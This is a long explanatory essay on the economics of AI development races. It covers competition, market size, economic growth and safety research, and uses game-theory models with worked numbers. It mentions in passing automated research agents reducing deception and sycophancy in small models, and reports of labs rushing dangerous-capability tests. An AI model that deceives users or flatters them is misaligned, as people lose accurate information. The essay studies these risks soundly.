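AI developers have both kinds of cost. They must pay to build a data centre before they can use it, but they can stop paying for staff, electricity and rented compute if the race ends. Whether each developer tries harder as others join may therefore depend on whether it builds data centres or rents compute. Both models predict that success comes earlier with more firms, but neither includes any danger, so they don't show how the number of firms affects conditional risk.

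The results of these models also depend on other assumptions. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) gives conditions under which the number of firms does not affect R&D. In *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026), firms rush to invest first if one firm's research largely substitutes for another's, but they invest at the same time if their efforts strengthen each other enough to remove the advantage of investing early.

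### The inverted U between competition and innovation

Data on ordinary industries suggest that more competition can increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 firms. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. The relationship was an inverted U, with innovation highest near the level of competition in the sample's typical industry, where margins were about 5 percent.

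Innovation might itself change profit margins, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at changes in competition caused by policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

They explain this by how close the firms in an industry are to each other. When two firms are level, tougher competition cuts their current profits by more than it cuts the profits they would earn after getting ahead, so both try harder to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so tougher competition mainly reduces what it could gain by catching up, which discourages it from trying. As competition increases, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation eventually falls.

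A laboratory experiment in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* supports this explanation. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues varied how much profit firms could keep when they were tied. When that profit was lower, players whose firms were tied invested more in research, while players who were behind invested less, especially when little time remained.

The inverted U itself is less certain. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers instead. *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025) reanalysed the British data with different statistical methods and found the inverted U again, with a probability above 99 percent. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and Gelman still had concerns about the measures of competition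 and innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes the wider evidence as mixed and warns that the number of firms is only one meaning of competition.

The explanation for the inverted U between competition and innovation assumes two firms in each industry throughout. Competition increases when firms that are level with each other can keep less profit, not when a third firm enters. The finding therefore offers little direct support for the view that a third AI developer would calm a race between two. It does suggest that the gap between developers matters as well as their number. Three evenly matched developers could race harder than ten if only one of the ten has a realistic chance of winning. Because the finding uses patents to measure innovation, a fall in innovation could mean slower development but not necessarily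 safer development.

### The case for having several developers

Even if extra developers don't reduce recklessness, they may be useful for other reasons. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that who controls AI matters as well as whether anyone can control it. AI can do many kinds of mental work and be sold worldwide, so a few companies could control much of the world's cognitive labour. They could then pressure a government by withdrawing services from its country, or ruin a firm by denying it access. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome and sees competition policy as an important defence. If there were several capable developers, a country or firm cut off by one could turn to another.

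This protection works only if the alternatives are nearly as good, and close rivals have the most reason to race. Carvalho also describes how rivalry between states could concentrate power. Under geopolitical pressure, governments might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help the companies buy up other businesses. Governments might then make these companies part of the national security system. The world could then have several competing developers while each country had only one. Rivalry between those developers would do little to protect citizens from the one in their own country.

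Forethought points out that developers can also compete by selling safer products, so a reputation for safety could earn back some of what they spend on it. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

Such a commitment is hard to make convincing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither offered to pause alone, even though both companies already had a reputation for safety to protect.

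Customers can also judge some kinds of safety much better than others. They notice when a model gives bad advice or leaks their data, but they can't easily tell whether its developer has a 1 or a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so even well-informed customers might not pay enough to prevent it.

Independent audits could give customers better information but might not slow developers down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. In Gan's calibrated model, which starts from an assumed 75 percent risk of catastrophe, raising every company's safety research from 5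 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the risk to about 54 percent. A rule limiting the share of compute that each company can spend on making models more capable lowers it to about 4 percent.

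## The view that the size of the prize and of the market drives the race

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models a race in which the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. With two players, raising the prize from a tenth of the value of survival to its full value makes the pressure seven times as strong. With the smaller prize, going from two players to five lowers the pressure by only a third. If that is roughly right, the money and power at stake matter more than the number of developers. Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the race is entirely possible but that business interests stand in the way (*The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable.*, a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers). *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for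 safety.

### What drug companies do when a market grows

It is hard to measure how much innovation a larger market brings, because a good new product also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population, which drug companies could not influence. They estimated how much people of each age spend on each category of drug, kept those spending patterns fixed, and let only the population change. As the baby boomers moved into middle age, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for drugs that young people use.

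One study found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 percent more new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and found a much weaker response of about 0.2 percent. Both studies support the claim that companies develop more new products for larger markets, but the size of the effect is uncertain even for drugs.

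Neither study measures competitive pressure, and even a company with no rivals would develop more drugs for a larger market. Regulators check that a drug is safe before anyone can sell it, so a company can't reach a bigger market sooner by skipping trials. AI developers have more freedom to skip safety tests.

### Racing for something with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race that could destroy the prize, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The main results depend on a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. "Market size" here appears to mean the number of firms in the race, not the number of customers, since UChicago Harris links the benefit of extra resources to races with fewer players.

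A simplified version with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Each firm puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If the first firm to reach AGI has put a share s into speed, it causes a catastrophe with probability s. Without a catastrophe, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. With one, every firm loses 50, whoever caused it. One unit of resources, spent entirely on speed, would produce AGI in 20 years on average, and firms value a gain about 5 percent less for each year they have to wait. At the Nash equilibrium:

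| Firms | Resources per firm | Conditional risk | Average wait for AGI | What each firm expects, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 32 years | +7.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 28.3% | 8.8 years | +15.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 33.3% | 15 years | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 33.3% | 7.5 years | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 35.8% | 7.0 years | −7.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 36.5% | 1.7 years | −9.5 |

The critical number of firms is four. With eight firms, every firm expects a net loss from the race, but a firm with one unit of resources would expect to lose 7.3 if it kept working on speed and 12.8 if it stopped. The other seven would continue, so it would still face the danger but could no longer win.

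To see why firms choose these shares, consider one that moves a little more into speed. This gives it an extra chance of winning now, which is worth W after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Winning also ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the value of carrying on. The extra speed makes its own AGI more dangerous, at a cost of C. The firm stops moving resources when

W − U = C.

Fragmentation lowers U, because a firm with more rivals is less likely to win if it carries on. That makes winning now more attractive, so every firm shifts resources from safety to speed. The table shows three ways to divide a pool of eight units. Two firms with four units each take 8.8 years on average and run a 28.3 percent risk. Four firms with two units each take 7.5 years and run a 33.3 percent risk, and eight firms with one unit each take 7 years and run a 35.8 percent risk.

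Giving every firm more resources brings AGI closer even if firms shift towards safety, because the shift is smaller than the increase in resources. Earlier arrival magnifies U, whether it is positive or negative. Below the critical size, U is positive and grows, so firms have more to lose by hurrying. They put a larger share of their resources into safety, and conditional risk falls. Above the critical size, U is negative and falls further. A firm's main consolation is that it might win, so it puts a larger share into speed, and conditional risk rises.

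The total risk over a limited period may rise even if the risk conditional on AGI being built falls. When two firms go from one unit each to four, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 27 to 68 percent, so the total risk over those ten years rises from about 8 to 19 percent, even though the AGI itself is safer.

These results imply that when there are few firms, limiting compute would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The paper also makes a case for a public project that puts safety first. A catastrophe is less likely if such a project wins, so private firms lose less if it beats them and have less reason to hurry.

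### What a larger prize changes

The simplified version can also separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the number of firms. If the prize rises from 100 to 400 while each firm still loses 50 in a catastrophe, the conditional risk with two firms and one unit each rises from 31 to 39 percent. Going from two firms to eight raises it less, from 31 to 36 percent.

But competitive pressure accounts for little of this increase. A lone firm with the same resources would also accept more risk for the larger prize, 37 percent instead of 29 percent. Adding a second firm raises the risk by about two percentage points for either prize. In this example, a bigger prize makes AGI more dangerous mainly because firms want the prize more, so removing their rivals would leave most of the added risk in place.

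The larger prize also raises the critical number of firms, which in this version is

2 + prize/loss from a catastrophe.

It goes from four to ten. More firms can race and still expect to gain, while the public faces a higher risk.

If the loss grows in step with the prize, however, neither the risk nor the critical number changes. This applies to firms that would lose only their profits in a catastrophe, like the two in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh. If its rival has stopped, such a firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. A larger market that doubles every profit leaves the percentages unchanged, so the firm stops at the same point. It has more reason to go further if profits rise more steeply, in percentage terms, as the technology improves.

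A larger market makes developers more reckless if they care about something besides profit that doesn't grow with the market, such as their own lives. A founder who would never risk death for a million dollars might risk it for control of a trillion-dollar industry. If a company has only its profits to lose, market growth raises its potential losses along with its potential gains, so it doesn't become more reckless in the same way.

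### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives conditions under which the size of a possible disaster doesn't affect rivals' caution, though most people would expect a big enough disaster to make them cautious. In the model, two states can each deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I, and it works as intended with probability p. If it works, it is worth V, and the state that deploys second gets a share S of that value. If it fails, each state loses D.

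When one state deploys, the two can expect

first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: SpV − (1 − p)D.

A state prefers to go first if the top line is larger. The term (1 − p)D is in both lines, because a disaster hurts both states whoever causes it. Subtracting one line from the other removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S)pV > I.

With p = 0.8, I = 8 and S = 0, each state wants to go first whenever V exceeds 10, whether D is 100 or a million.

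A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and if D is 100, it would wait until V reached 35. If the two states decided together and counted both their losses, they would wait until V reached 60. The paper calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose. At V = 30, the first state expects to lose 4 and the second expects to lose 20, but neither would lose anything if neither deployed. A worse disaster makes this region larger. If D is 1,000, a state with no rival would wait until V reached 260, while two rivals would still want to deploy at 10.

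In the paper's model, the disaster also cancels out when there are more than two rivals. On this account, the race depends on how much the prize is worth and how unequally the winner and losers share it. A more valuable AGI crosses the threshold of 10 earlier, when states have had less time for safety research. A very large prize can also justify the danger in the model's terms, since above 60 the two states would deploy even if they decided together.

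### When the disaster does not cancel

The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. The paper compares AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, with a payoff of about zero. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. With AGI, the paper assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy instead, with the same chance of disaster.

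If the rival's AGI would work with a different probability, q, and the second state gets no share, the advantage of going first is

pV − I + D(p − q).

A state that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster, D. At V = 30 and D = 100, a rival with q = 0.6 would leave it with an expected loss of 40 instead of 20. If every developer believes it is the careful one, they all hurry. An accident that convinces them AGI is more dangerous could then make them hurry more.

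Leading developers may well be driven by more than money. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on Kevin Roose's book about the race to argue that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen thinks it too cynical to explain their rivalry by money alone, since they all have plenty already. If distrust drives them, a smaller market would do little to calm the race.

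The same formula can also favour restraint. If the rival would wait until its AGI had a 98 percent chance of working, the state in the example would expect to lose 2 by letting the rival go first and 4 by going first itself. It would therefore hold back, and a larger D would give it more reason to do so. D cancels out of the comparison only if holding back adds no safety.

Other models allow rivals to respond to each other's restraint. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two players choose whether to accelerate before a race begins. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if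 its rival stops too. A larger potential disaster then does encourage restraint, provided that each firm can quickly see the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if firms learn this too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, even though it ends in certain disaster.

The cancellation result is therefore most convincing late in the race, when both sides can deploy and neither can tell whether the other is about to. Earlier, a state that holds back can still gain time or persuade its rival to hold back too.

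### Penalties and shared prizes

A penalty can restore caution if it falls only on the party that deploys. Suppose the first state pays P if its AGI fails, on top of its own loss of D. P is missing from the second state's line, so it doesn't cancel, and the first state waits until

(1 − 2S)pV > I + (1 − p)P.

When S = 0, a penalty P of twice D makes a state wait exactly as long as the two states would if they decided together. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 10 to 60. The penalty has to be twice D because the deploying state's own loss cancels along with its rival's, so P must replace both losses.

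Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens next. A certain penalty can be much smaller than one that applies only after a failure. With a 20 percent chance of failure, a certain loss of 40 deters as much as a possible loss of 200. The deposit would still be impossibly large if D were the cost of human extinction, and the paper recommends the approach mainly for disasters that people would survive. The approach also requires an authority that can take the money. A government could take it from a firm, but the model has no authority that could take it from the two states.

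Sharing the prize, for instance through the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, makes coming second less bad. In the example, a 25 percent share for the second state raises the threshold only from 10 to 20. Raising it to 60 takes a share of about 42 percent, or more if the disaster is worse. With equal shares, neither state gains by going first.

### Does one winner take everything?

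*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that the second state's share will be close to zero because AGI would speed up the winner's progress in every field, including military technology. Nobody can test this prediction yet. It is more plausible if AI can rapidly improve itself, since a lead of a few months could then become permanent. If progress slows at the frontier or rivals can copy the leader's advances, the second state may catch up before the first can use its advantage.

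For firms, the outcome of the race depends on the market. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, which favours a few large companies. The economists Korinek and Vipra examine this tendency towards concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). But customers can switch to a better or cheaper model, and several companies can share a market for years.

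The prospect of more than one winner is a weaker argument against racing than it may seem. In the example, a state that was sure of getting a quarter of the prize for coming second would still deploy at 20, long before deployment was worth the risk. The pressure disappears only if the second prize is nearly as good as the first. A state's beliefs about its share also matter more than the share it actually gets.

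Racing may also make the prize worth less than the winner expects. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. It also makes evaluations of danger less useful, because a developer under too much pressure to stop gains little from learning that it should. A state that wins by racing therefore gets an AGI that is less likely to work as intended, which makes winning less valuable. But a state that expects its rival to race anyway can't recover that value by slowing down alone.

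### Can developers keep the money?

AI could add a great deal to the economy without making its developers rich. If several companies offer similar models, competition lowers prices and customers keep most of the benefit. The prize for a firm is the part it can keep as profit, so a larger economy raises the prize only if some of the growth reaches developers. More rivals can also reduce the prize, which might make investors less willing to fund very expensive models.

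*The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues that it will become increasingly hard to earn a sustainable return on the huge investment in AI infrastructure. It contrasts the American race to AGI with China's "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70 percent adoption of AI by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and argues that the only race that pays is the one to spread the technology. A country that agreed would have less reason to be first to a new capability, since it could gain from using models that others developed.

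Disappointing profits would not necessarily end the race, though. Investors pay for research years before they learn what it will earn, so exaggerated hopes can drive a race as well as accurate ones. A government that wants AGI for its security might keep paying even after private investors had given up. If investors' hopes collapse, the number of developers may fall along with the prize. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first.

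### Does a larger market reward care?

A larger market can make some safety work more profitable, because a company that fixes a fault once can offer the improvement to every customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But it argues that leading AI companies neglect the research needed to understand and prevent rare catastrophes, and cites reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Market growth could therefore make everyday products safer while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

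A developer can also move compute from its customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates that doing so, with most of the compute moved early on, would cut an assumed 75 percent risk of catastrophe to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. In a larger market, the developer would have more revenue to pay for safety research, but it would also give up more sales for every chip it took away from customers.

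## The view that economic growth leaves less time for safety

Economic growth provides more money for AI safety research, but also for research that makes AI more capable. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the extra money does more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety.

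### Why growth could favour unsafe AI

Yudkowsky thinks safe AI needs a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without losing its original goals, and perhaps a better way to give the system the right goals initially. Both require a long series of insights, each building on earlier ones. Unsafe AI is easier to build from pieces that different people can work on at once, and it probably gains more from computing power.

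Suppose that safe AI requires 50 insights, each of which takes a year and can't begin until the previous one is complete. Unsafe AI requires 1,000 person-years of work, which any number of people can share. With ten people working on each, safe AI arrives after 50 years and unsafe AI after 100. If growth pays for 40 people on each, unsafe AI arrives after 25 years, but safe AI still takes 50.

Yudkowsky expected people to reply that growth also brings more donations to safety research and more brilliant researchers. Yudkowsky answered that growth also brings more money and brilliant researchers to the rest of the AI field, which can make better use of them. Yudkowsky would therefore have preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

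Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person who gets a chance to speed up growth should take it. He did not propose slowing the world economy, and thought that such efforts would probably achieve very little and that many would be risky. He was comparing reaching the same level of development sooner or later, for instance if the world had reached its 2013 level in 2003, rather than asking whether a poorer world would be wiser.

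The argument applies even to a developer with no rivals, which would have less time for safety if extra money sped up its other research more than its safety research. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that waits for the missing safety insights may lose the race.

### Wei Dai's example

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied to Yudkowsky with a different argument for the same conclusion, one that works even if safety research is easy to divide. In his example, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while safe AI takes 2,000 units and receives 1 a year. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. Dai estimated that if work on both grows by 5 percent a year, unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years (the exact figure is 36).

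However fast the economy grows, safety receives a tenth as much work as unsafe AI, so only 100 of the 2,000 units it needs are complete when unsafe AI arrives. But growth leaves less time for an event that could change this outcome, such as a treaty or a surge of interest in safety. If the chance of such an event is 2 percent a year, the chance that it happens in time is 87 percent over 100 years but only 52 percent over 36.

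Dai accepted that growth might make a helpful event more likely in a given year, but doubted that this would make up for the lost time. In this example, the chance would have to rise from 2 to about 5.4 percent a year to do so. If the chance grew in proportion to the economy, growth would make no difference. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if helpful events depend more on the passing of time than on the size of the economy.

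The outcome could change if safety research grew faster than everything else. Yudkowsky pointed out that the movement behind safety research was already growing faster than the economy. The table shows how fast safety research would have to grow, starting from 1 unit a year, to be complete when unsafe AI arrives.

| Economic growth per year | Unsafe AI arrives after | Growth that safety work needs per year |
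|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years | 4.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 7.4% |
| 4% | 41 years | 14.9% |
| 5% | 36 years | 17.2% |

Safety work that grew by 10 percent a year would take 55 years to finish. That would be soon enough if the economy grew by 1 percent a year, but too late if the economy grew by 4 percent.

However, a faster-growing economy might also help the safety movement grow faster. Another commenter guessed that it would, but less than proportionally. Even a response well short of proportional could be enough, because in the table, the growth that safety work needs only doubles when economic growth quadruples from 1 to 4 percent.

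Growth might also be neutral. *Existential risk and economic growth* is a later online discussion of a model in which risk peaks and then falls as the world gets richer. A commenter there raised both Dai's and Yudkowsky's arguments, along with Nick Bostrom's comparison of new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is a disaster. Faster growth means drawing the balls sooner, but it doesn't change how many are black. Dai and Yudkowsky would reply that people can use the time between draws to prepare.

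### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, made the most detailed criticism in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky's argument depends on five claims:

- Whether AI is safe or unsafe matters more for the future than anything else.
- AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
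- Safety depends mainly on having a theory of how AI can keep its goals stable.
- The main difficulty with that theory, compared with work on unsafe AI, is that its insights must come one after another.
- A 1 percent boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how far AI work is divided among people.

Christiano gave none of these claims more than an even chance and put the chance that all five are true below 1 percent. Christiano guessed that even if all five were true, a year in which the economy was 1 percent more productive would make the future only 0.002 percent worse. Multiplying that loss by a 1 percent chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002 percent, which many other effects of growth could outweigh.

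Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps, which he called the "unpacking fallacy". A critic could have listed many things that seemed necessary for a moon landing, including some that turned out not to be, and left out other ways of getting there. The steps also aren't independent, so each may become more likely if the earlier ones are true.

Yudkowsky dismissed the claim about timing as irrelevant and merged the two about the theory of stable goals. He gave odds of 5 or 10 to 1 for the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the merged claim, and at least 10 to 1 for the last. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives at least 50 percent, compared with Christiano's less than 1 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about AI, not from the number of steps.

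Yudkowsky also argued that the size of the effect doesn't matter if the question is only whether growth helps or harms. On this view, growth is harmful if safe AI is more likely than unsafe AI to need insights that come one after another. But this argument covers only one effect of growth, and a larger effect in the other direction would make growth good overall. Yudkowsky accepted that this was the argument's main weakness, since growth might have many small benefits that together outweigh the harm.

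Christiano thought that a lower risk of war was one such benefit, and that it mattered far more than the effect Yudkowsky described. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but Christiano expected it to speed up wars and accidents less, so fewer of them would happen before AI reached any given stage of development. In Dai's example, if the chance of a major war is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of one before unsafe AI arrives is 39 percent without growth and 17 percent with 5 percent growth, because growth shortens the wait.

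War also affects how carefully people develop AI. Christiano expected that a country trying to win a war would choose less safe research and run less safe systems. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, war raises enmity, which increases competitive pressure even if the number of developers stays the same.

Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would lead to better decisions about AI. Christiano imagined someone deciding whether to run an AI or delay, and thought that better education and public debate would make the right choice more likely. Yudkowsky answered that growth would also bring the decision forward, leaving people less time to develop deep theories first. His argument relied on the possibility that a single project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which Christiano considered unlikely.

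### Peace, prosperity and wisdom

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Armstrong and Bostrom, also saw benefits in growth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) quotes his observation that higher and rising incomes per person go together with stable democracy and peace. This is a correlation, and peace may cause growth as much as growth causes peace. Shulman also suggested that AI may progress largely independently of the wider economy. If slow growth led to wars that set off an AI arms race, it would bring AI sooner.

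Faster growth isn't necessarily safer, even if a richer world is more peaceful. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that if AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, the wisdom people gain per unit of growth matters, not the wisdom they gain per year. Suppose an index of good government rises by 1 point a year when the economy grows by 1 percent a year, and by 3 points a year when it grows by 4 percent. By the time the economy has doubled, the index will have risen 70 points in the slow-growing world, which took 70 years, but only 53 points in the fast-growing world, which took less than 18.

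Growth could also change who takes part in the race. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that as poor countries develop, more of them can afford to compete in an arms race, which makes coordination harder, although they may also become more willing to join international institutions. A government with a tight budget might give up weapons, or it might cut its spending on risk analysis.

### Can researchers work on safety in parallel?

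Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions but reached the opposite conclusion in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013). If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, which should help work that is hard to divide.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 units of work and has ten researchers at a time, each doing 1 unit a year over a 40-year career. The project takes 100 years, and each career covers 4 percent of it. If growth doubles everyone's productivity, the project takes 50 years and each career covers 8 percent, so fewer people have to start again from the beginning. If growth doubles the number of researchers instead, the project also takes 50 years, but each career still covers 4 percent.

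Christiano agreed with Grace that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about the direction of this effect. Their view depends on growth making researchers more productive, including at thinking, rather than more numerous. Robotic cars, one of Grace's examples of progress, would give researchers more hours to think by freeing them from driving, but wouldn't help them understand a hard proof in fewer hours. Grace acknowledged that growth could be harmful if it sped up most activities but not thinking, though she considered this far from obvious.

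Other commenters questioned whether safety research is so hard to divide. One pointed out that peer review and similar institutions already let many people contribute to work that seems to need a single line of thought. Another suspected that people overestimate how sequential their own work is, and proposed asking whether two copies of a researcher would achieve more in six months than one copy would in a year. If they would, the work is easy to divide.

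The effect of growth may differ between parts of the safety problem. Dai thought plenty of people had the technical skill to eventually help make self-improvement stable, but far fewer had the philosophical talent to work out how to give AI the right goals. If so, more money could speed up the technical work but barely speed up the philosophical work.

### What has changed since 2013

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, and AI investment now grows so much faster that general economic growth has little effect on how much time there is for safety. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, doubled its quarterly revenue in the year to November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold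 each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

If work on unsafe AI in Dai's example grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be complete in about five years. If faster economic growth then added 4 percent a year to that instead of 1 percent, unsafe AI would arrive only about six weeks sooner, compared with almost 30 years sooner in the original example. But AI investment can't outgrow the economy forever, and once it stops rising as a share of the economy, general economic growth will matter more again.

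Dai's argument now applies better to growth in AI investment. The reference developer in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses ten times as much compute to make models more capable as it does for safety, the same ratio as in Dai's example. With unsafe work growing 2.5-fold a year, safety work would have to grow about fivefold a year to be ready in time.

AI systems that do safety research might speed it up. A developer can run many copies at once, and if each copy works faster than a person, even insights that must come in sequence can arrive sooner. More compute would then help safety research too, which would weaken Yudkowsky's assumption that more compute mainly helps unsafe AI.

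In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that agents can do safety research when a test quickly shows whether an idea works. It is weaker evidence about larger models, or about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether an AI will keep its goals as it improves itself.

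AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

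AI agents can speed up safety research only so much if people still have to judge the results. Suppose judgement takes up a fifth of a safety project's time and can't be divided or sped up. Even an unlimited number of agents could then make the project at most five times as fast. Research to make models more capable may be delayed less, because a benchmark score often shows whether a change has worked. Until AI gets better at judging safety research, extra compute will help most with the failures that researchers already know how to measure.

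## The view that a richer world develops AI more safely

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of survival, because the world would spend less time at each dangerous stage and people would sooner be rich enough to want much more safety. Slower growth leaves more time to prepare for dangerous AI, but it also prolongs any danger that already exists.

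### Danger from waiting and danger from moving forward

State risk is the danger per year of staying at a given level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy civilisation in any year that countries keep them. Transition risk is the danger of each step forward, such as switching on a new kind of AI that nobody fully understands.

Suppose the world has to pass through ten levels of technology to reach safety. If it spends ten years at each level and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 63 percent. At twice the speed, the world spends 50 years in danger instead of 100, and the chance falls to 39 percent. But if the risk comes from reaching each new level, at 5 percent per level, the total chance is 40 percent at either speed.

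The two kinds of risk also differ in what happens if progress stops. Under state risk, a world that stays forever at a level with a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe will eventually have one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Under transition risk alone, stopping is the safest choice. A commenter in *Existential risk and economic growth* argued, about an early version of the model, that if growth halted for a thousand years, the danger should drop to almost nothing because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

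Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases by letting the annual danger rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual danger by 2^ζ but halves the time spent in danger, so the total danger over a given stretch of progress changes by a factor of

2^(ζ − 1).

For pure state risk, ζ is 0 and the total halves. In the simplest case of transition risk, ζ is 1 and the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, the total doubles. This could happen if developers who hurry have no time to learn from one step before taking the next.

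When both kinds of risk exist, an intermediate speed may be safest. Suppose waiting carries a risk of 1 percent a year, and each step carries a risk of 4 percent at one step a year, 2 percent at one step every two years, and 1 percent at one step every four years. The total risk per step is then about 5, 4 and 5 percent respectively. According to a passage in a later version of the paper (December 2025), quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can be finite in such cases but is always positive if there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in that version that the safest rate "may easily be high".

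Competitive pressure could therefore improve the odds of survival if developers would otherwise move slower than the safest speed. In Gan's model, training a stronger AI system adds transition risk, and keeping one in use adds state risk. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so the safest speed is unknown.

### Why richer people give up more for safety

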